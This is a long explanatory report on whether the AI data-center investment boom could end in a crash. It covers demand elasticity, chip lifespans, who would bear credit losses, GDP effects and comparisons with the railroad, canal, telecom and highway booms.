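Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks, standard tests of what models can do, has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that takes 13 chips this year will take one chip next year. All the chips will still be in use if customers want 13 times as much work done, but about 40 percent will be idle if customers want only eight times as much.

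The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. An elasticity of 1 means that use rises just enough to keep total spending the same. If prices fall as fast as costs and nothing else changes, then after a 13-fold fall in cost:

computing capacity needed ÷ capacity needed before = 13^(elasticity − 1)

Revenue changes by the same factor, because customers buy more work but pay a thirteenth of the price for each piece.

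| Price elasticity | Growth in use | Change in capacity needed and in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.8-fold | falls by 40 percent |
| 1.0 | 13-fold | none |
| 1.1 | 17-fold | rises by about 30 percent |
| 1.23 | 23-fold | rises by about 80 percent |

An elasticity above 1 is therefore enough to keep existing data centers busy, but filling new ones takes a higher elasticity. If American capacity grows from 57 GW today to 240 GW by 2032, or about 27 percent a year, the elasticity would have to be about 1.1 for lower prices alone to fill it. Revenue would have to grow by roughly 80 percent a year to reach the $3.7 trillion that Van Nieuwerburgh thinks investors need, which would take an elasticity of about 1.23.

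Small differences between these elasticities compound over time. If costs fell 13-fold each year for three years, the industry would need only about a fifth of its original capacity at an elasticity of 0.8, but almost six times its original capacity at 1.23.

If the price of a token had also fallen 13-fold over the past year, Nolting's 20-fold growth in use would imply an elasticity of about 1.17. That would be enough to fill the planned data centers but not to earn the revenue investors need. The real elasticity could be higher because the average price customers pay has probably fallen much less. Epoch AI measures the cost of a fixed level of ability, but many customers switch to newer, more expensive models. The elasticity could also be lower because some of the growth came from better models and would have happened without any price cut.

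Better software can extend the useful life of old computers if demand is strong, because it lets existing chips do more work, much as better optical equipment let existing fiber carry more traffic. Better chips tend to shorten that life, because they compete with the old ones, whose owners may have to lower rents to keep customers.

Even if demand is elastic in the long run, customers may need several years to find uses for much cheaper AI. Data centers could be partly unused during that time.

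### What does the investment itself suggest?

Companies that invest this much presumably expect to earn the money back. Jessica Wachter of the Wharton School and Jonathan Wachter of the investment firm Point72 used this assumption to estimate how productive AI would have to be to justify the spending.

Wachter and Wachter assume that the last dollar companies invest just breaks even. In their model, the amount of equipment companies want rises in proportion to AI's productivity. They begin with 2022, when the five hyperscalers invested $155 billion. If that spending only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wears out each year, they owned $620 billion of equipment.

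The five companies' investment from 2024 through 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including a forecast for 2026 and the economists' own estimate for 2027. If AI productivity jumped by a factor *m* before 2024, the companies would want *m* times as much equipment. In billions of dollars:

155 + 620 × (*m* − 1) + 3 × 155 × *m* = 2,452

The first term is the cost of replacing one year's wear on the old equipment, the second is the cost of expansion, and the third is the cost of replacing three more years' wear on the larger stock. Solving the equation gives *m* = 2.7, so the AI industry's productivity would have to rise 2.7-fold for the investment to make sense.

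That single jump adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, on top of ordinary growth. The economists then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Added GDP, percentage points | AI's share of the economy | AI investment per year afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 percent | 5 | 8 percent | $441 billion |
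| One | 50 percent | 20 | 19 percent | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25 percent | 58 | 39 percent | $3,192 billion |

Only the 5-point estimate comes from investment data. The rest of the range, up to 58 points, depends on the two 50 percent chances, which the economists chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. Even 5 points is far above some other estimates. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu looked at which tasks AI could perform and concluded that it would raise productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years.

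The required jump also depends on smaller assumptions. The model treats all of the hyperscalers' 2022 investment, including Amazon's warehouses, as AI equipment. If less of it was AI equipment, the jump would have to be larger. If equipment lasts longer, so that only 15 percent wears out each year, the required jump falls from 2.7-fold to 2.2-fold.

The biggest assumption is that the companies are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be too optimistic, as they were about fiber, or that each company may be building for a market that only one of them can win. To test the second possibility, they repeated the calculation for each company as if it were the only survivor. The required jump ranged from 2-fold for Amazon to 6-fold for Oracle, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the spending. They write that the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history" if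 the productivity gain doesn't appear.

The same method would have given a very wrong answer in 2000. Telecom companies had more than doubled their capital spending in five years, and an economist who assumed they were right would have inferred a huge rise in demand just before they went bankrupt. The method shows what companies must believe, but it is not independent evidence that customers will come.

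In the model, if no further jump arrives by 2030, yearly AI investment settles at $441 billion, about 40 percent less than the five companies planned for 2026, because companies would have the equipment they wanted and would only need to replace it. Van Nieuwerburgh's Brookings forecast requires about $1.5 trillion a year through 2032. AI could therefore meet the expectations behind today's spending and still not justify the rest of the projected buildout.

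### What is left of $100 after five and ten years?

The table shows how much of a $100 investment in each asset would remain over time if the asset lost value evenly over its lifespan. The lifespans for computers and buildings are in line with the range that Wachter and Wachter discuss. The others are rough assumptions. Railroad track, for example, included rails that wore out fairly quickly as well as embankments and tunnels that could last a century.

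| Asset | Assumed life, years | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computers, short life | 4 | $0 | $0 |
| AI computers, long life | 6 | $17 | $0 |
| Data center building | 20 | $75 | $50 |
| Power connection | 40 | $88 | $75 |
| Railroad track | 40 | $88 | $75 |
| Fiber-optic cable | 25 | $80 | $60 |
| Typical AI campus | mixed | $24–36 | $17 |

After ten years, an AI campus would retain about a sixth of its original value, compared with well over half for track or cable. The comparison is a little unfair to AI because it leaves out locomotives and telecom electronics, which wore out faster.

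Equipment usually loses value gradually rather than becoming worthless on a fixed date. In their main calculation, Wachter and Wachter subtract a quarter of the remaining value each year. At that rate, $100 of AI computers would be worth $24 after five years and $6 after ten.

These figures are also a poor guide to what an asset would sell for in a glut. 360networks built a transatlantic cable that sold for 2 percent of its cost when it was nearly new. Long-lived assets can also prolong a glut, as fiber did in the United States, where most of it was still unused in 2005. A glut of AI computers should end sooner, because many would be obsolete within a few years and owners could choose not to replace them.

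### How long do the chips last?

The hyperscalers have several times changed their estimates of how long their servers last. Microsoft and Alphabet both raised theirs from four years to six, and Meta gradually raised its from four years to five and a half. A longer estimated life spreads a server's cost over more years, which increases reported profit in the earlier years. The change raised Alphabet's net income by $3 billion in 2023. These extensions and a similar one at Amazon reduced the four companies' combined yearly depreciation by more than $10 billion.

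Amazon partly reversed course in February 2025, when it cut the estimated life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five because, it said, technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. It also took a $920 million charge for equipment it was retiring early.

Microsoft said it had extended its estimate of how long servers last because better software let it run them more efficiently. That is reasonable, but Microsoft made the change in mid-2022, when most of its servers did ordinary cloud work. AI chips run hotter and improve faster than ordinary server chips. Wachter and Wachter mention estimates of only two to three years for AI chips in heavy use, and Allianz Trade's *AI bubble o’clock, Japan’s spendy stimulus and EM central banks* points to shorter product cycles for AI chips. Van Nieuwerburgh suggests five to six years.

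A chip can be worth running long after it stops being a good investment. In Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus, each chip accounts for about 2.4 kilowatts of power, including cooling, which costs about 19 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the rental price fell from $3.33 to 50 cents an hour, the owner would still do better running the chip than switching it off, even though the rent would never cover what the chip had cost.

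Old chips can stay in use for a long time when there is power to spare. Where power is scarce, the owner may prefer to replace them early with newer chips that do more work per watt. A chip's useful life therefore depends partly on the grid, and a power shortage would make the shorter estimates more likely to be right.

The table shows why a year or two makes a big difference. The typical campus holds about 84,000 chips and would earn about $2.5 billion a year if customers rented all of them around the clock at $3.33 an hour. The yearly cost includes the computers and electricity, plus the cost of the building and power connection spread over 20 years.

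| Life of computers, years | Yearly cost, $ billion | Share of hours rented to break even | Same, if rents fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 87 percent | impossible |
| 4 | 1.7 | 68 percent | impossible |
| 5 | 1.4 | 57 percent | impossible |
| 6 | 1.2 | 49 percent | 98 percent |

The true thresholds are higher because the table leaves out staff, repairs and interest. Interest of 6 percent on the full $8.2 billion would add 20 percentage points in the first year. The newest chips may rent for more than $3.33, which would lower the thresholds, but rents would have to stay reasonably high for years. Rents for older chips usually fall as better ones arrive, so a campus could lose money even when it is almost full.

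### What could a later buyer reuse?

Someone who bought a bankrupt data center five years after it opened would get a building, cooling equipment, a power connection and old computers. To run the latest models, the buyer would probably need new computers, which make up most of the cost of a data center. Even if the old data center were free, the buyer would save at most about a third of the cost of building a new one.

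Buyers of bankrupt fiber networks saved much more, because they got trenches and cables that were already in place and only had to add electronics. Reorganized railroads also kept their routes, bridges and stations.

The power connection may be the most valuable part of an abandoned campus. Developers can wait years for a new one, and an existing connection could supply a different data center or perhaps a factory. The building is less certain to be useful, because it may be poorly suited to future chips, as many older data centers are to today's. Van Nieuwerburgh also warns that computing could move out of large data centers and onto phones, vehicles and factory equipment.

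Whether a data center gets used also depends on its location. Companies can train AI models far from their customers because training doesn't require quick responses. Many everyday uses of AI do require them, so companies usually prefer to run those closer to large cities. A remote campus built for training could be hard to rent to anyone else, even if demand for AI was strong.

Unlike track and cable, the old computers can be moved, so a buyer could ship them to a place with cheap electricity and use them for less demanding work. But if many data centers failed at once, the glut of second-hand chips could make prices very low. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is hard to judge how much lenders could recover, because data centers combine long-lived buildings with fast-changing hardware.

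In early July, Allianz's chief economist, Ludovic Subran, warned that some data centers could become technologically obsolete, Wallstreetcn reported. Shortly before, according to the same report, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund had objected to using long-term debt to pay for equipment that changes so quickly.

Railroads show that a network can eventually turn out to be too large without having been a waste. American track mileage grew from 9,000 in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, then fell 63 percent to about 93,000 by 2020. Wachter and Wachter point out that the decline came decades after the boom, mostly because cars and highways took the traffic. Railroad owners had a long time to use their track before a competing technology arrived, whereas the owners of AI chips will have only a few years to use theirs.

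### What replacement does to the GDP comparison

Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of 3.63 percent of GDP appears to leave out the cost of replacing computers. If companies used the computers they bought in 2025 and 2026 for five years and then replaced them, they would spend up to $0.8 trillion more by 2032. That would raise AI's average share of GDP by about 0.3 percentage points.

Replacing computers would matter much more after 2032. The computers in 183 GW of new data centers would cost about $5.1 trillion at today's prices. Replacing them every five years would cost about $1 trillion a year, or roughly 2.5 percent of GDP in 2032. The share would be about 3.1 percent if they lasted four years and about 2.1 percent if they lasted six. Keeping the data centers up to date could therefore take about the same share of GDP as building the railroads did.

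If demand were lower than expected, owners could spend less than that by replacing fewer computers or buying newer ones that did the same work with less power. But they could not stop replacing computers for long without losing the capacity they had built, whereas a railroad company could often put off replacing its track for years.

Subtracting wear narrows AI's lead over the railroads, because it removes far more from AI investment than from railroad investment. If companies spent the $10.3 trillion evenly over eight years and computers lasted five years, about $4.8 trillion of the value would remain at the end of 2032. AI's net investment would average about 1.7 percent of GDP a year, compared with 1.3 percent for the railroads in 1872–1890. That is a lead of about 30 percent, instead of the 62 percent in the Brookings comparison.

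## Who would bear the losses if AI investment fell sharply?

Shareholders would lose the most money in an AI crash, but bank losses could do more harm to everyone else. In the October interview that Xu transcribed, Van Nieuwerburgh asked whether a crash would resemble 2001, when share prices collapsed but banks stayed sound, or 2008, when banks took heavy losses and cut lending throughout the economy. He said nobody yet has the measurements to answer this.

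### How much AI debt do banks hold?

By Van Nieuwerburgh's preliminary count, the joint ventures and other separate entities that finance data centers have borrowed about $1.4 trillion, and banks hold $700 billion to $800 billion of it. He finds it reassuring that most of this debt is long-term, as at Hyperion, because long-term debt makes a sudden loss of funding like that of 2008 less likely.

Van Nieuwerburgh's count is much higher than another recent estimate. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the school, estimates that project finance, securitization, private credit and loans secured by chips total about $545 billion. That is less than the $700 billion Van Nieuwerburgh attributes to banks alone, so he must be counting other kinds of debt too. Adding the $520 billion of ordinary hyperscaler bonds that Hepp counts separately brings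 the total to only about $1.1 trillion.

The Federal Reserve's own figures, published in November, show that the largest American banks have "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to the buildout (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). This measure is broader because it includes loans to large technology companies and electric utilities, most of which would probably survive an AI crash.

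Van Nieuwerburgh puts banks' leverage at about 90 percent, so roughly $100 billion of their own capital backs $1 trillion of loans. A 10 percent loss on those loans would equal all of that capital. Banks could still draw on the capital behind their other assets, which are many times larger. The loss would probably not threaten the banking system as a whole, but it could threaten a bank that had lent far more to AI projects than its competitors had.

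### How would a loss reach the banks?

Many banks lend to private credit funds, which then lend to data centers. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, these funds borrow about half of their money. Suppose the owners of a $100 million data center put in $20 million and a fund lends the other $80 million. The fund raised $40 million of that from pension funds and other investors and borrowed the other $40 million from a bank. The table shows who would lose money if the data center had to be sold, assuming the fund owns nothing else and nobody has guaranteed the loan.

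| Sale price, $ million | Owners' loss | Fund investors' loss | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 |

The bank loses nothing until the data center has lost 60 percent of its value. If it had made the $80 million loan itself, it would start losing money after a 20 percent fall. Banks' losses in a crash would depend on both how much they lent and how they lent it.

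A data center can keep repaying its debt as long as its tenant pays the rent, so a fall in AI share prices would not cause these losses by itself. Lenders face losses when the tenant leaves or fails, or when a loan comes due and nobody will refinance it. Hepp notes that project loans come due much sooner than hyperscalers' bonds, so Van Nieuwerburgh's point about long-term debt applies better to Hyperion than to many other projects.

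Hepp also estimated that in a severe crash, AI-related shares would lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion of their value, while lenders would lose $60 billion to $140 billion. The lenders' loss is about 6 to 13 percent of the debt he counts, and at most about 1 percent of what shareholders would lose. He calls the scenario an illustration and does not estimate how likely it is.

Private credit funds and funds that specialize in AI infrastructure would take most of the credit losses. Their investors are pension plans, university endowments, insurers owned by private equity firms, and shareholders in business development companies, which lend to private businesses. Hepp expects banks to lose less because most of their loans are first in line for repayment. If his rough figure for private credit is about right, the result would look more like 2001 than 2008.

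These losses might also take a long time to appear. Private loans rarely trade, so a fund can lower their recorded value gradually, and many funds limit how much money investors can withdraw. Business development companies were already limiting withdrawals in November, and investors were taking out more than they put in, according to Fan Zhijing's (樊志菁) *美联储重磅报告* ("Major Federal Reserve report", 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai summarizing the Fed's findings. Withdrawal limits reduce the risk of a run because the funds don't have to sell their loans in a hurry, but a retiree who needs the money may have to wait.

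### What if the guarantor is in trouble too?

A guarantee moves a loss from the lender to the guarantor. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a company to borrow $35 billion, buy AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, the new company could sell the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, would cover any remaining loss to the senior lenders.

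Broadcom would be most likely to have to pay if demand for AI chips collapsed, which would also reduce its profits. Hepp compares Broadcom to the bond insurers of 2008, whose guarantees were weakest when investors needed them.

Nvidia has given an even larger guarantee, of up to $105 billion, for a campus in Ohio. Nvidia would have to pay if a tenant became insolvent or failed to make up missed payments, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The guarantee takes effect in stages as leases begin and shrinks over 20 years.

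Guarantees like these are a small part of the $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments that the Fed found at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. More than $1 trillion is rent on leases that have not yet begun. The other $2 trillion or more consists of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay even if it no longer wants the goods. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the companies' filings and found that guarantees for other companies made up about 4 percent, or roughly $120 billion. Most of the rest was the seven companies' own leases and orders.

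The $3 trillion is therefore a poor measure of what lenders could lose. If demand for AI fell, the seven companies would still have to pay for buildings and chips they no longer needed. Their shareholders would lose money, but their suppliers, their landlords, and the banks and funds that had lent to those landlords would still get paid. This protection lasts only as long as the seven companies can pay, which is less certain for Oracle than for Microsoft.

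### Which exposures are known?

Private lenders would probably take the first losses, but much less is known about them than about publicly traded bonds and the largest banks.

| Holder or guarantor | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bond investors | more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing | how much each kind of investor holds |
| Large U.S. banks | close to $1 trillion of exposure | how much goes through private credit funds, and who gets repaid first |
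| Private credit funds | about $200 billion, by Hepp's estimate | a reported total |
| Life insurers and pension funds | they hold some of the riskier debt | how much they hold, directly and through funds |
| Guarantors | about $120 billion of guarantees for other companies | how much they could pay if several projects failed at once |

The same institution can also appear in several rows. An insurer may own Meta's bonds, invest in a private credit fund and buy securities that depend on data center rents. All of these could lose value if demand for AI fell, even though they look like separate investments. Lenzu warns in a Liberty Street Economics post that insurers, asset managers and pension funds could therefore take losses on several kinds of investment at once.

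Life insurers may be the weakest of the large holders. According to Fan, the Fed considers banks resilient, with capital near record highs, but finds that leverage at the largest life insurers remains historically high. Most life insurance customers, unlike bank depositors, can't withdraw their money overnight, so insurers can hold a bad investment for years. But a large enough loss could still make an insurer insolvent.

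Central banks have become more worried during 2026. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements wrote that the risks to the economy and financial stability "appear moderate." They also wrote that share prices had run far ahead of prices in the debt market, which suggests that lenders were less optimistic about AI than shareholders. In the Fed's autumn survey of 23 banks, funds and other market participants, 87 percent named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in May. Respondents were also worried about high share prices and cyberattacks that use AI, so not all of the answers concern debt.

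The European Central Bank warned in its November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing makes the true demand for AI hard to judge. In January, the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would lower global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. Neither institution has predicted a banking crisis.

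### Do bond defaults do as much damage as bank failures?

*Corporate Bond Default Risk* (2011), by Kay Giesecke, Francis Longstaff, Stephen Schaefer and Ilya Strebulaev, uses data on American corporate bond defaults going back to 1866. It found that the railroad crisis was far worse for bondholders than the Great Depression. From 1873 through 1875, companies defaulted on 36 percent of all corporate bonds by face value. In 2001 and 2002, after the telecom boom, companies defaulted on only a few percent a year, despite WorldCom's bankruptcy.

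*Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Default Crises* (2014), by the same economists, found that waves of bond defaults had much smaller effects on the economy than banking crises did, even though companies had often owed about as much to bondholders as to banks. This was true even in crises when companies defaulted on 20 to 50 percent of their bonds.

A likely reason is that a bank passes its losses on to borrowers who had nothing to do with them. If a pension fund loses $1 billion on railroad bonds, its members are poorer. But a bank that loses $1 billion of capital may have to cut its lending by $10 billion to keep the same leverage, so a sound business may not be able to get a loan.

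The finding supports Hepp's view that an AI crash would be less damaging than 2008 if investors outside the banks took most of the losses. It would be less reassuring if Van Nieuwerburgh is right that banks hold half the debt, or if banks lost money on their loans to private credit funds.

The historical evidence also has limits. Estimates of yearly output in the nineteenth century are rough, so it is harder to see how much a wave of defaults reduced output, and some crises, such as the panic of 1873, involved both bonds and banks.

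### How much would growth fall?

Even if no bank failed, the economy would slow because companies would build fewer data centers. The Carnegie Endowment puts this year's spending by the largest American technology companies at about 2 percent of GDP, so halving it would cut spending by about 1 percent of GDP. Telecom companies cut their investment by the same proportion, half, between 2000 and 2003.

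GDP would fall by less than that, because imports would fall too. Computers make up two thirds of the cost of a data center. If American companies import between two thirds and nine tenths of their computers and produce everything else at home, imports account for about 45 to 60 percent of the total cost. Halving investment would then directly reduce GDP by 0.4 to 0.55 percent.

Furman's simulation, in which the whole buildout raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, suggests a smaller loss of about 0.15 percent.

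Van Nieuwerburgh has described the boom as much more important to growth. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," he said in Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* (July 2026). He had found that AI investment accounted for nearly all American GDP growth in late 2025. That comparison probably doesn't subtract imports, which would overstate AI's contribution. It also assumes that nothing would have replaced the data centers, though some of the workers, electricity and money would have gone to other projects.

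Falling share prices could do more damage than the cut in construction, because people who own shares spend less when their wealth shrinks. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a $10 trillion fall in the value of shares would reduce spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. At the same rate of 2 cents per dollar of lost wealth, the $14 trillion loss at the top of Hepp's range would reduce spending by $280 billion.

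The table combines these effects for a crash now and for one in 2029. The second column assumes that AI investment follows Van Nieuwerburgh's path until then, reaching about $1.4 trillion a year, and that share prices fall by the same number of dollars.

| Effect on GDP, percent | Investment halves from its 2026 level | Investment halves from its projected 2029 level |
|---|---|---|
| Less investment | −1.0 | −1.9 |
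| Fewer imports | +0.45 to +0.6 | +0.85 to +1.15 |
| Less consumer spending | −0.65 to −0.9 | −0.55 to −0.75 |
| Total | about −1 to −1.5 | about −1.3 to −1.8 |

The American economy normally grows by about 2 percent a year after inflation. If all of these effects came in one year, a crash now would reduce growth to between 0.5 and 1 percent, while a crash in 2029 could bring it close to zero. The slowdown would be milder if companies took three years to cut their investment, as they did after the telecom boom, or if foreign investors bore much of the loss from falling share prices.

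The losses would be worse if workers who lost their jobs also cut their spending, or if banks reduced their lending. The Fed could respond by cutting interest rates, as it did in 2001. Lenzu warns that high inflation could make this difficult, because measures that support financial markets may also push prices up. But a fall in AI investment would reduce demand for memory chips, electricity and construction workers, which should help bring inflation down.

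Taxpayers and electricity customers could lose money too. Many states have given data centers tax breaks, and a state gets little in return if a project closes early. If a utility builds a power plant for a data center that never opens, regulators may let the utility recover the cost from its other customers.

### Would the strongest companies buy up their rivals?

Wheeler fears that an AI crash would leave a few companies in control of the industry, as the railroad failures of the 1890s did. This could happen because AI companies differ so much in financial strength. Microsoft and Alphabet could still afford to buy rivals in a crash, while OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave could lose the outside money they depend on. Hyperscalers that already own stakes in AI developers would be natural buyers. American merger rules could make such purchases easier, because they allow a company to buy a failing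 competitor if, among other conditions, no other suitable buyer has come forward.

There are good reasons to doubt that a crash would have the same result as in the 1890s. A farmer in 1895 often had only one railroad nearby, while a company that uses AI can rent computing from a data center hundreds of miles away. A crash would also make computers cheaper for new companies, as the telecom crash did for network capacity. Buying American developers would not eliminate all competition, either. In July 2026, a Chinese laboratory released a free AI model that came close to the best American systems and that anyone with suitable computers could run.

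The hyperscalers might not want the assets either, because a company with too many data centers would gain little from buying more. It would be more interested in an AI developer's researchers, customers and models, so consolidation seems more likely among developers than among data center owners.

If regulators decided in advance to block large companies from buying failed competitors, lenders could lose more. The companies with the most cash would often bid the most, so excluding them would lower the price that creditors received. Regulators could reduce this problem by looking for other buyers first, or by letting a large company buy the data centers while a different buyer took over the AI developer.

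### Would better disclosure help?

Van Nieuwerburgh proposes that regulators work out, before a crash happens, who would bear the loss on each major project if demand fell short. They would record who owns the project, who owes the debt, who has signed the leases and who has guaranteed the construction or the final value. He also wants a review of accounting rules, which could change when a company must include a joint venture's debt with its own. His aim is to help investors price the risks correctly, not to stop them from financing data centers.

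Fed governor Michael Barr gave another reason for more openness, warning that hidden exposures can worsen a sell-off because "it is hard to know where risk resides," according to Lichtenberg. An investor who can't tell which insurer holds bad loans may sell the bonds of all insurers, including sound ones.

Companies already disclose a lot, and Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's $3 trillion figure from public filings. But those filings show what the seven companies have promised, not which funds and insurers would take a loss if a smaller company failed. Stricter rules for Meta or Microsoft would do little to reveal that. Hepp focuses more on the lenders, and thinks pension plans and other investors should press private funds to name the companies their loans depend on.

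Stricter accounting could also make companies look more indebted than they are. If Meta had to record all its future rent for Hyperion as well as its full guarantee, it would be double counting, because the guarantee applies only if Meta leaves, and it would never owe both for the same period. Recording the expected cost would avoid this, but Meta would have to estimate how likely it was to leave, and it would have a reason to choose a low number. A simpler rule would require companies to publish the cost of staying and the cost of leaving side by side.

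Regulators could collect loan terms confidentially and publish only totals, as they already do with some information about private funds. This would protect terms that lenders may consider commercial secrets. The Fed has begun to model several AI scenarios, including one in which the technology disappoints. To tell from those models whether a crash would look like 2001 or 2008, the Fed would need to know much more about banks' loans to private credit funds and about what those funds own.

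## How far can earlier booms predict what happens to AI?

Size was a poor guide to how the interstate highway and telecom booms ended. In Van Nieuwerburgh's September figures, each took about 1.1 percent of GDP a year, but highway construction slowed gradually over two decades, while the telecom boom ended in more than twenty bankruptcies. Size was an even worse guide in his March draft, where the highways took twice telecom's share, because the larger boom didn't crash.

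Adding his other two cases, canals and electrification, doesn't make size look like a more useful predictor. The table lists all five booms, from the smallest share of GDP to the largest.

| Boom | Percent of GDP per year | Main builders | Debt | Competition for the same customers | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrification | about 0.5 | private utilities | heavy | little after the early years | no crash by 1925; holding companies failed in the 1930s |
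| Canals | 0.66 | mostly state governments | heavy | strong | state defaults in 1841–42 |
| Telecom and fiber | 1.10 | private companies | heavy | strong | crash |
| Highways | about 1.1 | state governments | almost none | none | slow decline |
| Railroads | 2.24 | private companies | heavy | strong | crashes in 1873 and 1893 |

### Debt, competition and deadlines

Railroad and telecom companies borrowed heavily, competed for the same customers and needed revenue in time to pay their interest. The highway program had no lenders, no rivals and no need to earn a profit. Since each case had all three conditions or none, these cases can't show which condition matters most. Canals and electrification help a little because they had only some of the three.

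Relying on borrowed money and tolls was risky even for governments. New York borrowed to build the Erie Canal, which opened in 1825, and tolls soon more than covered the interest. Other states copied it, expecting tolls to repay their bonds, but many of their canals ran through thinly settled country or competed with better routes. After financial crises in 1837 and 1839, the states could no longer sell enough bonds to finish the work. Eight states and the territory of Florida stopped paying their debts in 1841 and 1842, although some of them had borrowed mainly to set up banks.

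Electric utilities also borrowed heavily, because they had to build power stations and lines before they could serve anyone. At first they competed fiercely. According to *Edison's Lesson for the AI Age*, an investment newsletter by visserlabs, 45 utilities once tore up the streets of Chicago. The companies then merged, and from 1907, more and more states let a single utility serve each area at regulated rates that normally covered its interest.

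The worst trouble came later, from holding companies that had borrowed to buy the utilities' shares. Samuel Insull's group, the best known, collapsed in 1932, but most of the local utilities kept running. Their experience suggests that builders can carry a lot of debt if nobody can undercut their prices, but it is only one case.

AI companies compete as hard as the railroads did, and their chips wear out quickly, so they need revenue soon even when their loans run for decades. They still have less debt relative to their earnings than the telecom carriers had, though it is growing.

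Van Nieuwerburgh similarly writes in the March draft that financial stress often follows a fast, debt-financed expansion if demand disappoints or credit tightens. This is true but of little use for prediction, since almost any heavily indebted company gets into trouble when its revenue falls short. The hard part is predicting whether demand for AI will disappoint, and railroad passenger numbers don't help with that.

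### How much can a few cases show?

Two of the three main booms crashed. If every boom had the same chance of crashing, the 95 percent confidence interval for that chance would be 9 to 99 percent. Adding canals as a crash and electrification as a quiet ending makes three crashes in five booms, which narrows the interval only to 15 to 95 percent.

The cases are also not a random sample, because people remember some booms for their size and others for ending badly. Suppose a country had 100 investment booms and 20 of them crashed. If historians remembered 80 percent of the crashes but only 10 percent of the booms that ended quietly, they would remember 16 crashes and 8 quiet endings. Two thirds of the booms they remembered would have crashed, even though only one in five of all the booms did.

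Shipping companies and ports spent heavily on container ships and terminals in the 1960s and 1970s, but few people mention containers when they discuss AI.

Van Nieuwerburgh's list is better than most in this respect, because it includes the highways. The economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, whose work for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) models the AI boom as a race, compares it with the American canal mania of the 1830s, Britain's railway mania and the dotcom boom, according to Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust*. All three ended badly, so the list can show how a boom turns into a crash, but not how often that happens. visserlabs compares AI with electrification instead and concludes that AI is not a bubble.

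### What happens after share prices double?

The economists Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You used a larger sample in their 2017 paper *Bubbles for Fama*. They chose cases by a rule that ignored what happened afterward, so booms that ended quietly were as likely to be included as booms that crashed.

According to CXO Advisory's *Equity Industry/Sector Price Run-ups and Future Returns* (2024), the economists counted an American industry as having a price run-up if its shares rose by more than 100 percent in two years, beat the overall market by more than 100 percent over the same period and gained at least 50 percent over five years. They counted a fall of 40 percent within two years as a crash.

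Of 40 sharp run-ups in an industry's share prices, 21 (about 53 percent) ended in a crash. In a randomly chosen two-year period since 1928, the chance of a crash was 14 percent, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles* (2017). A crash was therefore almost four times as likely after a run-up.

With 40 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 37 to 68 percent. The real range is probably wider, because several industries sometimes boomed in the same years, and one market-wide crash could end all of their booms at once.

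Selling after a run-up was not an easy way to make money either. Greenwood and his colleagues found that average returns after these run-ups were not unusually low, because some industries kept rising. Health care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by an average of over 65 percent a year for three years, according to the investment blog The Irrelevant Investor. Someone who sold in 1978 to avoid a crash would have sold before the shares more than quadrupled.

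The sample included warning signs besides the price itself. Crashes were more likely when shares had become more volatile, when companies had issued a lot of new stock and when the price rise had sped up. These signs improved the odds of spotting a crash but couldn't be used to predict its date.

The rule is hard to apply to AI because AI companies are so large. Suppose they made up 40 percent of the stock market and their shares rose by 150 percent in two years, while all other shares rose by 20 percent. The whole market would rise by 72 percent, mostly because of AI. AI shares would have beaten the market by only 78 percentage points, so they would not qualify, even though their prices had more than doubled.

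The study also covers share prices, not construction or debt, so it doesn't show how often companies stopped building or defaulted after a run-up.

### Can rational investors cause a boom and a crash?

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed that share prices in a new technology can rise steeply and then fall even if investors use all the information they have, so a crash doesn't prove that investors were foolish.

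In their model, nobody knows at first how productive the technology will be. Only a few small companies use it, so investors who also hold many other shares worry little about the risk. As good results come in, investors expect higher profits and share prices rise. If the results are good enough, the whole economy starts to adopt the technology. A failure would then hurt almost every company at once, and investors could no longer avoid the risk by spreading their money. They therefore demand a higher return, which pushes prices down.

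A standard formula shows how prices can fall while the outlook for profits improves:

share price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − dividend growth)

If investors expect a dividend of $4 that grows by 3 percent a year, and they require a return of 7 percent, a share is worth $100. If good news then raises the expected dividend to $4.80, but wider adoption raises the required return to 9 percent, the share's value falls to $80 despite the higher expected dividend.

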